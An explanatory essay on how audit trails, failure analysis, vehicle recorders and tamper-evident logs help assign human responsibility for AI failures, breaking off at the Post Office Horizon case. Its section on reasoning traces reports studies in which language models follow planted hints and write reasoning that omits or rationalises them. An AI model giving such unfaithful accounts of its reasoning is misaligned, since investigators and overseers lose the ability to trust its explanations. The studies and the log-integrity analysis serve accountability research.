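# Audit Trails, Failure Analysis and Testing as Means of Assigning Human Responsibility for AI Failures

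## What does it mean to hold a person responsible when an AI system fails?

Philosophers, lawyers and engineers study which people or organisations should answer for the result when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis, turning down a sound loan application or steering a ship into another vessel. The system itself cannot answer for the failure, because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person and most philosophers deny that one can be a moral agent, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. That leaves the people who designed, tested, bought, supervised or used the system, and the organisations they work for.

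Engineers have proposed practical aids for deciding who among these should answer for a failure, including audit trails, failure analysis and testing before release. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system did and what people decided about it, which an organisation keeps so that others can check it later. Failure analysis is a structured inquiry into how a failure happened or could happen, and what would prevent it. How much these aids help depends on which meaning of "responsible" is intended.

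### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues start from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separate four senses: causal, role, moral and legal.

A person is causally responsible for a harm if they are one of its causes, even a minor one. The usual check is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails when another cause would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a hospital lets either of two managers release a diagnostic tool, and both sign the form. If either manager had not signed, the other's signature would still have released the tool, so neither counts as a cause. Porter and colleagues therefore prefer a wider test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Either manager's signature,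 together with the hospital's rule and the defect in the tool, forms such a set, and the set would not be sufficient without the signature. Under this test both managers are causes, and the tool may be one too, since causes need not be people.

Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. A safety engineer has a duty to look for hazards whether or not anything ever goes wrong. Porter and colleagues add that people can assign such duties badly. A duty should be clear, suit its context, lie within the person's power and not clash with the person's other duties. For example, a rule that drivers must instantly take over from an autonomous car gives them a duty they cannot fulfil.

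Moral responsibility is the sense of responsibility that involves blame. Within it, Porter and colleagues distinguish owing others reasons for an outcome from deserving blame for it. Others can fairly ask a person for reasons if the outcome was the person's own voluntary doing. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of a kind that the duty covers. Most serious crimes require both the forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind. A person can be liable without being to blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong though nobody thinks the employer behaved badly.

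Apart from such special rules, a person must have caused a harm to be blamed or held liable for it, but causing it is not enough. NHS England has advised patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. An investigator who finds that a nurse's keystroke was one cause of an overdose has not yet shown that the nurse is to blame or liable.

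### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly given two conditions for holding someone like the nurse responsible. The person must have had control, meaning the ability to act otherwise, and knowledge, meaning that he or she knew or should have known what might follow. Ignorance does not excuse a person who had a duty to find out.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn weaken both conditions, control and knowledge, for everyone involved. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for how it is used as long as it behaves predictably, as the operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is at fault if it doesn't. But suppose an office tower's elevators learn from the building's traffic and adjust their own settings to cut waiting times. An elevator leaves an executive on the 34th floor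 for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal of money. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer didn't choose the settings that caused it and couldn't have predicted them. At most, the manufacturer could prove that average waiting times would eventually fall.

Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which an AI system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Porter and colleagues trace the difficulty to how engineers build most current AI systems, which reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so. The gap can also arise with systems that stop learning before they are sold, because a builder may still be unable to predict what such a system will do in a new situation.

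Tigard (2020) denies that the gap exists, arguing in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, makes a more limited case with an example. A driver who knows that she has epilepsy sets out anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the civilians it kills, because the commander could have foreseen strikes of that kind, even without being able to predict that particular one.

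Matthias and the handbook chapter differ on how specific foresight has to be. For Matthias, someone must have been able to predict and avert the particular act, while under the chapter's standard it is enough that someone could have foreseen harm of that general type. Where the type is familiar, the chapter's standard seems better, since courts and ordinary people already apply it to drivers, doctors and dog owners. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. A smaller gap in responsibility remains, since even by the chapter's account nobody may be to blame for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Whether a given failure falls into that gap depends on what warnings people had, what tests they ran and what they decided to ignore.

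Even a real gap might matter less than it seems. The same chapter argues that an engineer can often repair a faulty system even when there is no one to punish. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

### Accountability, many hands and the nearest human

Blame also differs from accountability, which is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another that can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who called the judging party the forum. A forum may be a court, regulator, parliamentary committee or journalist. To set up such a relation, someone has to decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be to blame. Cooper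 and colleagues observe that a company officer may have to answer because of his or her position, or because the company can afford to pay. So the elevator's manufacturer could owe the building's owner a full explanation of the lost half-hour even if Matthias is right that no one deserves blame for it.

When a forum wants an explanation, often dozens of people each know only part of it. Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), applied it to software and named three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Machine learning has increased the number of people involved. Cooper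 and colleagues point out that a developer may now build a product on a model that another company trained, which was itself the work of many people.

The problem of many hands is easy to confuse with the responsibility gap, but the two call for different remedies. The handbook chapter illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor in several respects. Several people were clearly responsible, but it was hard to know who was responsible for what, and to what extent. Good records can resolve that uncertainty, but they cannot close a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible.

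When many people contribute to a failure, a common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, answers that if this excuse clears one person, it must clear all the others too, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson also holds executives to a looser standard of foresight. It is enough that an executive should have known that drilling crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip safety steps, even without foreseeing which crew would skip which step.

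In practice, blame for a failure rarely spreads evenly over everyone involved and tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. Elish's examples include the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who had no direct indicator of the cooling water level they were supposed to manage. Automation tends to create such positions because it leaves people with monitoring, the role they do worst, according to older research discussed in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026).

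This finding makes it harder to close the responsibility gap by holding the user responsible. The handbook chapter calls the commander, or the occupant of a self-driving car, the most obvious culprit. That may well be true of a commander who has a staff, a briefing and a choice of weapons. But a car's occupant knows only in general that such cars can hit cyclists, while the manufacturer knows far more about when and why, and can do far more about it. A theory of responsibility therefore has to look beyond the first person who meets its conditions.

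### Shneiderman's proposal

To address the problem of many hands, Thompson proposes that an organisation appoint particular people in advance to watch over its structure and correct its defects, so that if they neglect the job "we will know whom to blame". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made a related proposal for AI in 2020 and published a shorter version in 2021. It draws on civil aviation and other fields with long experience of dangerous machines. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties reliable systems to "appropriate technical practices, which support human responsibility". *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (2020), published later that year, lists fifteen recommendations for three levels of organisation.

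| Level | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Team: reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation: safety culture | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training oriented to safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standard practices |
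| Industry: independent oversight | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance companies that compensate for failures; non-governmental and civil society organisations; professional organisations and research institutes |

The technical practices are at team level. An audit trail shows who did what and when, and Shneiderman compares it to an aircraft's flight data recorder. Workflows set out the stages of a machine-learning project, from gathering users' requirements to collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Bias testing looks for data or results that treat some groups unfairly. An explainable interface lets a person whose mortgage application was rejected see why and decide whether to change something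 or contest the decision.

Shneiderman, in a talk also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that design reviews and analyses of failures "will clarify the role of human responsibility, even as automation increases". The records could help show whether the two conditions for blame are met. A test report that reached a manager before release is evidence of what the manager knew, and a named sign-off identifies someone who could have refused approval. These records are of little use unless somebody with authority reads them, which is a reason for the other two levels. Review boards, auditors, insurers and regulators are forums in Bovens's sense because they can demand an explanation and act on it.

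According to the magazine Research Features, which summarised the work, each of the fifteen recommendations still needs research to validate it, no industry is likely to adopt all of them, and Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades. Shneiderman also sees two difficulties that closely resemble the problem of many hands. Engineers can test every component of a self-driving car or a health-records system and still not know how the whole will behave. The components also come from many suppliers, who may change them from one day to the next.

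Any practice that promises to make human responsibility clear has to help answer four questions after a failure: what happened, why it happened, who could have prevented it, and who had a duty to prevent it. The first two concern causes, and a log of the machine's behaviour helps answer them. The third concerns control and knowledge, so an investigator also needs evidence of what people saw, when they saw it and what they were free to do. For the fourth, no recording of the system in operation will show who had that duty. Someone must have settled it beforehand, in a job description, a contract or a statute.

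## What has to be recorded so that a failure can be traced to people?

To show who had a duty to prevent a failure, an audit trail has to record people's decisions as well as the system's behaviour. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what such a trail should hold for a large language model, software that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Many organisations already have much of this material, but it is scattered across unconnected training software, configuration files and email threads. The summaries developers publish with a model describe it only at release. Programs that track training runs record later changes, but they often leave out who approved a change and why.

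### The stages of a system's life

A developer that trains a model from scratch starts the trail by recording where each part of the training data came from, what its licence allows, how the developer filtered it and which version went into training. A bank or hospital usually buys a finished model, so its trail starts with the choice of that model. The buyer records the exact version, the supplier, the uses it intends or rules out, and the person or team who will own the system once it is running. Ojewale and colleagues want this recorded because the buyer takes on the model's limitations, and the supplier may change the model later.

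Next, the buyer adapts the model. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the buyer's own data, or leave it unchanged and add standing instructions, a database connection or filters. Instructions need version numbers just as trained models do, since rewording them can change the system's answers. The evaluation entries contain the test results, what the tests covered and which limitations people knew about when they approved the release.

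At deployment, the trail should show which version went live, for which users and with which settings, and who had the power to change it or take it offline. Once the system is in use, the trail includes regular checks, complaints and incidents. For each incident, it should show when someone noticed the problem, who handled it, what evidence they looked at and what they decided.

### Events and decisions

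Ojewale and colleagues give every entry in the audit trail the same fields: an identification number, the time, the system, the actor (a person or a program), the type of event, the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment, and the details. Each entry also carries hashes, short codes computed from the contents of the trail that let a reader detect later changes. Because entries share identifiers, an investigator can pick out all the entries for one deployment and put them in order.

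Software writes most entries, for example when a training run ends or somebody changes a setting. People have to write the entries that record decisions. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A waiver lets a team depart from a normal safeguard for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone states that something is true, for example that the licence covers the planned use. Each of these entries records who made the decision, the reasons, any conditions, the models or datasets it applies to and the supporting documents.

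Without these entries, a trail can point to the wrong person. The automatic entries will show that an engineer switched on a new version, but not that a manager ordered it. This leaves the engineer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### A bank's mortgage chatbot

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical bank. The bank buys a model and fine-tunes it on past customer service records to answer questions about mortgages, while human loan officers still make the final lending decisions. Months after the launch, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer had followed the chatbot's advice, but the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. An invented log for this case might look like this.

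| Date | Actor | Type of entry | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Model risk committee | Approval | Allows fine-tuning of the bought model on dataset 7 |
| 20 February | Training software | End of training | Produces chatbot version 1.3 from dataset 7 |
| 24 February | Testing software | Evaluation | Version 1.3 gives suitable advice in 94% of test cases; no test case has an irregular income |
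| 26 February | Head of digital channels | Waiver | Allows release without tests on irregular incomes, to 10% of customers, until 30 April |
| 2 March | Release software | Deployment | Version 1.3 goes live for 10% of customers with instructions 12 |
| 14 April | Engineer A | Change of settings | Replaces instructions 12 with instructions 13 |
| 11 May | Engineer B | Wider release | Opens the chatbot to all customers |
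| 19 May | Chatbot | Conversation | Version 1.3, instructions 13; hash of the questions and answers |

Suppose the customer is a self-employed builder whose income varies from month to month. The log shows that the builder used version 1.3 with instructions 13, that the bank had never tested the chatbot on people with such incomes, and that the head of digital channels knew this when signing the waiver. The waiver had expired eleven days before Engineer B opened the chatbot to everyone, and neither engineer's change has an approval attached.

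The missing approvals are harder to interpret. Engineer B may have acted alone, or a manager may have approved the release by phone and nobody recorded it. Stricter rules could prevent this ambiguity. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors might require an approval entry before any deployment entry. If the bank had extended that rule to wider releases and enforced it in software, Engineer B would have needed someone's recorded approval first.

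The log also doesn't show why the advice was bad. The bank might suspect instructions 13, which it introduced shortly before the conversation, but Ojewale and colleagues stress that a trail shows the order of events, not what caused what. Version 1.3 might have given the same advice under the old instructions. The builder might also never have mentioned a varying income, which nobody can check from a hash. To find out, the bank would have to get the full conversation from another store, rerun it with the old instructions and interview staff. Staff would also have to explain who was supposed to notice that the waiver had run out, unless the waiver named someone.

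Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of their audit trail, which plugs into common software for training and serving models. They have not tried it in a real investigation, so the case for it still rests on how plausible such examples are. They call for field experiments on whether having a trail changes how people behave.

### Recorders in robots and cars

The bank's failure took months to develop. When a robot or a car causes an accident, an investigator also needs to know what happened in the last few seconds. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and data on the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this "ethical black box" to discover how and why a robot caused an accident.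 SAE's recommended practice for car makers, *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), notes that such data may be the only account of a collision when no human is driving.

Some cars already have to carry a recorder. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over steering and speed within a motorway lane. Governments agreed it in 2020, and it came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty register (2020). Under the January 2023 text, which the car-industry portal MarkLines reproduces, a driver can switch the system on only while the recorder is working.

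This recorder stores much less than the one Winfield and Jirotka proposed. It adds an entry only when something on a fixed list happens:

- The driver switches the system on.
- The system switches off, because the driver pressed the control for it or took over by steering, braking or accelerating.
- The car asks the driver to take over, for instance because the system has failed or the driver has unbuckled the seat belt.
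- The car reduces or ignores the driver's input.
- The car starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, begins to stop by itself or detects a collision.

Each entry gives the date and the time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to identify which software version was running.

An investigator can tell from such a log whether the person or the system was driving. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over at 14:03:10, the driver takes the wheel at 14:03:13, and the car hits a barrier at 14:03:14. The entry for the request shows that the driver had about three seconds to grasp the situation. Without that entry, the log would show only that the driver was in control at impact, and the crash would look like human error. Under the regulation, if the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. Timestamps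 in whole seconds limit this reasoning, because the log must show the order of two events within the same second but need not show how far apart they were.

Nothing in the log would show why the system could not deal with the barrier, or who at the manufacturer approved the software. To find out who approved it, an investigator can look up the recorded software version in the manufacturer's own audit trail, if there is one. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the responsible UN working party saw the recorder's main purposes as monitoring safety and showing when the automated system was in control. The working party accepted that others might also use the data to settle liability.

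UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that governments adopted newer UN rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs shows that, during the drafting, the experts on recorders agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Under the draft, manufacturers would also have to provide data in standard formats and explain how to interpret it, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Without that requirement, an investigator might have to rely on the manufacturer to decode evidence about its own product.

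### Reasoning traces as evidence

Images can show what was in front of a car, but not why its software braked late. Language model records seem more useful for explaining decisions, because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An organisation can store this text, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. To an investigator, it looks like a statement of reasons from the time of the decision.

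Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain-of-thought trace needs further checks before anyone treats it as an explanation of a model's answer. A trace explains an answer only if the answer depended on the steps in the trace and the trace includes every factor that mattered. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace shows no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the trace would look for the wrong fault.

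Researchers usually test traces by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position.

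Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They put hints about the answer into exam questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, only 25% of Claude's reasoning traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's contained an acknowledgment of the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment on twelve models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer in the hint. Young then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the model had acknowledged in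 each trace that the hint played a part.

Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but the share varied from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often. The share also depended on the kind of hint, at 79.4% for the supposed unauthorised access, 53.9% for the professor and only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

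These figures depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a looser standard, and that the supplier may have updated the model. A second scoring method, which searched the same traces for telltale phrases and then had other models judge the unclear cases, raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%.

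Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also notes evidence from earlier work that traces are more accurate when a model needs the written steps to do the task. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything out, but it is more likely to need written steps for a long mortgage affordability calculation. The trace of such a calculation may therefore deserve more trust than the hint tests suggest.

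An organisation that wants to keep traces has to store the model's reasoning as well as the answer the user sees. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the hint. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the trace, 32.4% had them in both texts and 11.8% in neither. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned the hint in its visible answer in 819 cases. The search was crude, since some of the listed words, such as "source" and "consistent", also turn up for unrelated reasons. Even so, a bank that kept only what its customers saw would probably lose the best clue in many cases.

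What a trace mentions is therefore more useful than what it omits. If the mortgage chatbot's trace mentions an instruction to promote a certain product, the bank has a lead, but such an instruction may have shaped the advice even if the trace does not mention it. Either way, the bank can do as Young did and rerun the conversation without the suspected influence, which amounts to a but-for test. This works best if the bank has recorded the full conversation, the instructions, the settings and the exact model version, and if that version still exists. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may have replaced it.

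### Storage, retention and privacy

Text is fairly cheap to store. The model with the longest traces in Young's experiment typically wrote about 3,800 tokens, or pieces of words, per question. At around four characters a token, that is about 15 kilobytes. A chatbot that gave 100,000 such answers a day would fill about 550 gigabytes in a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Reading it all is harder. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of records, so investigators will need software to summarise the records and flag anything unusual.

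Images and sensor data take up far more space than the log of takeovers and requests. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warned that a duty to keep non-essential data would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage. Its members have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is reasonable, because the log already shows who was driving.

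How long to keep a record depends on how late a complaint may arrive. The builder's came about two months after the conversation, and others may take years. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. A footnote to the 2023 text mentions a possible capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which would correspond to six months of use at about fourteen entries a day. That is enough for a crash that police investigate the same week, but the relevant entries could be gone if a dispute began a year later. Ojewale and colleagues do not propose a fixed period, but they ask each organisation to enter its retention policy in the trail. This would help a later investigator tell whether a missing record had expired or someone had removed it.

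Long retention also increases the privacy risk. People who ask about mortgages reveal their income and debts, and sometimes a divorce or an illness. Ojewale and colleagues would therefore keep as little raw text as possible in the main trail. An entry for a conversation could contain the time, the versions, a hash and perhaps a summary without personal details, along with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people can open. The trail can also record each time someone exports evidence from it.

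A hash lets the bank check a conversation without storing it in the trail. If the builder produces a copy, the bank can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. A match shows that the copy is exact. But nobody can reconstruct a conversation from its hash, so if the bank has deleted the fuller log and the builder kept no copy, the content is lost. Hashes also protect short, predictable messages poorly. Anyone who can see the hash of a "yes" or "no" answer can hash both words and see which one matches, unless the bank added a secret value before hashing.

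Vehicle rules protect privacy by leaving some details out of the record. UN Regulation 160, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers crash recorders. It excludes the car's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. Regulation 157 lets national law require something similar when an investigator downloads the log of who was driving together with the crash data. The download then shows the number of seconds before the crash recorder was triggered instead of clock times. In the earlier example, if the impact triggered the recorder, the download would show that the car asked the driver to take over four seconds before the impact and that the driver did so one second before it. Those intervals preserve the information needed to judge the driver's chance to react. The record doesn't need to identify the car, because an investigator at the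 scene already knows whose it is and a researcher comparing thousands of crashes doesn't need to know.

The names of the people who run a system are harder to leave out. A bank can replace a customer's name with a number in almost every entry, but an approval or waiver is of little use for assigning responsibility if nobody can find out who signed it. Ojewale and colleagues also worry that employers could use such logs to watch their workers. They want organisations to let only people with a legitimate reason see the logs, and to record that access.

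## How can an outsider know that the record is complete and true?

The organisation that keeps an audit trail often has the most to lose from it. In the mortgage chatbot example, anyone at the bank with access to the log could change the waiver's expiry date from 30 April to 31 May, so that the waiver seemed to be still in force when the chatbot opened to all customers. A regulator or a customer's lawyer needs a way to detect such a change without trusting the bank.

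### Hash chains

Most methods for this rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text or file of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. Ojewale and colleagues use a common function, SHA-256, in their working version of an audit trail. Its hashes are 256 bits long, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so in practice a forger cannot write a new entry that matches an old hash.

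In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues start their chain with the fixed word "GENESIS". The table shows four entries from the bank's log, with invented four-character hashes. The last column shows what the hashes would be if someone changed the waiver's expiry date and recomputed them all.

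| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 February: test results for version 1.3 | GENESIS | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 26 February: waiver until 30 April | 7c1e | a94b | 5b88 |
| 3 | 2 March: release to 10% of customers | a94b | 03df | c27a |
| 4 | 11 May: release to all customers | 03df | e620 | 91f3 |

Suppose the forger changes only the date in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets 5b88, finds a94b in the file and knows that someone has altered the entry. If the forger also replaces the stored hash with 5b88, it no longer matches entry 3, which still gives a94b as the previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its hash to c27a, which doesn't match the previous hash given in entry 4. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the links in the same way.

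A forger who controls the whole file can recompute all the remaining hashes. Once entry 4 has its new hash, 91f3, every link fits again, and an auditor who sees only the file will find nothing wrong. An ordinary laptop could do this for a million entries within minutes. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. Without entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain, and the file contains no trace of the release on 11 May. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Replaying it exposes these two forgeries only if the auditor already knows what the last hash should be.

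### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The bank can solve this problem by regularly sending its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as a regulator or a commercial timestamping service. The hash can be public, since nobody can read the entries from it. If the regulator received e620 on the evening of 11 May, the bank cannot later present a log that ends in 91f3, or one that stops at 03df. Ojewale and colleagues mention such outside anchoring as an option, but the version they built has only the chain.

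Entries made since the last deposit can still be changed. If the bank sends a hash on the last day of each month, its staff have until 31 May to rewrite the record of what happened on 11 May.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) sets out what outsiders need when they cannot trust the keeper of the log at all. A program that adds an entry gets back a signed summary of the whole log up to that point and immediately passes it on to auditors. The auditors also have to compare the summaries they receive, because a dishonest keeper might maintain two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. At least one of the auditors must be honest. The paper stresses that somebody has to do the checking, because a keeper who knows that nobody will examine a summary can safely tamper with the entries behind it. A regulator that files the bank's hashes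 and never asks to see the log therefore gets no protection from them.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain takes a lot of work. To confirm that a single waiver belongs to the log, the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the last hash, and in the version by Ojewale and colleagues this requires the contents of every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimated that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries, whereas their own method needed three kilobytes.

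*Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains the Merkle tree using a log of four records. The software hashes each record separately, giving A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Hashing AB and CD together gives the root, a single code for the whole log. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the bank gives the auditor the record and two hashes, A and CD. The auditor hashes the record to get B, combines A with B to get AB, combines AB with CD and compares the result with the root that the bank lodged earlier. If they match, the log contained this exact record when the bank lodged the root.

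Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and therefore one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* records needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. Eight records need three hashes, 1,024 need ten, and 1,048,576 need 20. The bank could therefore use 20 SHA-256 hashes, which take up 640 bytes, to prove that it had logged the waiver without showing the auditor any of a million other entries.

Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that the keeper can also prove that today's log continues last month's. The keeper supplies selected hashes, from which the auditor computes both the old root and the new one. If both match the lodged values, nobody has changed the older entries. Their design also lets a keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else has disappeared, which would suit a bank that has to erase customers' data after a fixed period. The prototype could handle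 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a mortgage chatbot.

Merkle trees already protect logs on the public internet, such as those of Certificate Transparency, which list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can check these logs for certificates issued without permission. In a design document for such logs, Google separates checks that any user can make, such as whether the log includes a particular item, from full audits, which require downloading the entire dataset and which it expects only a few dedicated auditors to do. A similar division would make sense for AI systems. The self-employed builder could check that the log includes his conversation, but only an auditor with much wider access could look for a pattern of bad advice.

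### Signatures, write-once storage and attestation

A hash shows whether an entry has changed, but not who wrote it. To show this, the writer can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a separate signature for each writer or organisation. If the head of digital channels signs the waiver with a key that the bank's system administrators cannot use, the administrators cannot change the expiry date without invalidating the signature, even if they recompute every hash. This protection disappears if the administrators hold all the keys. A signature also shows only which key was used, so an assistant who knows the head's password could have signed the waiver.

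Write-once storage prevents entries from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. It guards against accidental changes and stops many insiders from tampering, but an outsider has to trust whoever built and configured it. Crosby and Wallach made this objection to the commercial products of their day, and noted that trusted hardware must also withstand an attacker who has full physical access to it. Lodged hashes make tampering detectable but cannot prevent anyone from destroying a log, so it makes sense to combine them with write-once storage.

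Hardware attestation lets an outsider check that a machine was running the logging program an auditor had inspected, and not a version that omits some entries. A chip in the computer hashes the programs that the machine loads and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. *Who Governs the Machine* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) includes hardware attestation in a proposed framework for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools or directing other systems. It also recommends SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program an identity it can prove cryptographically. Because this identity belongs to the program and not to a person, it could establish which agent had changed a customer's account, but an investigator would need another record to find out who set that agent to work.

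### Unaltered, complete and true

An outsider who has made all these checks knows that the record has not changed since the bank lodged its hashes, but the record may still be incomplete or false.

Cryptography can only partly show that a log is complete. A lodged hash exposes the removal of an entry, but not the failure to write one. If an engineer changes the chatbot's instructions with a tool that isn't connected to the log, the hash chain will still verify. Attestation reduces this risk on the machines that have it. To find other omissions, an investigator has to compare the log with a record that another party produced independently. For example, if the model's supplier billed the bank for 120,000 conversations in May and the log contains 100,000, then about 20,000 are missing.

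Cryptography does not make an entry true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could "insert garbage" into the log, and their design would preserve the garbage unchanged. It would also preserve honest mistakes. If the bank's testing software miscounted, the log would permanently contain a false claim that version 1.3 gave suitable advice in 94% of test cases. Cryptography might even make matters worse if a judge or regulator mistook proof that nobody had changed the figure for proof that the figure was right.

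### The Post Office and Horizon

British courts made a mistake of this kind with software that involved no AI. Most British post offices are small branches run by self-employed subpostmasters, who had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office equipped thousands of branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon began to show losses that subpostmasters could not explain. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting.

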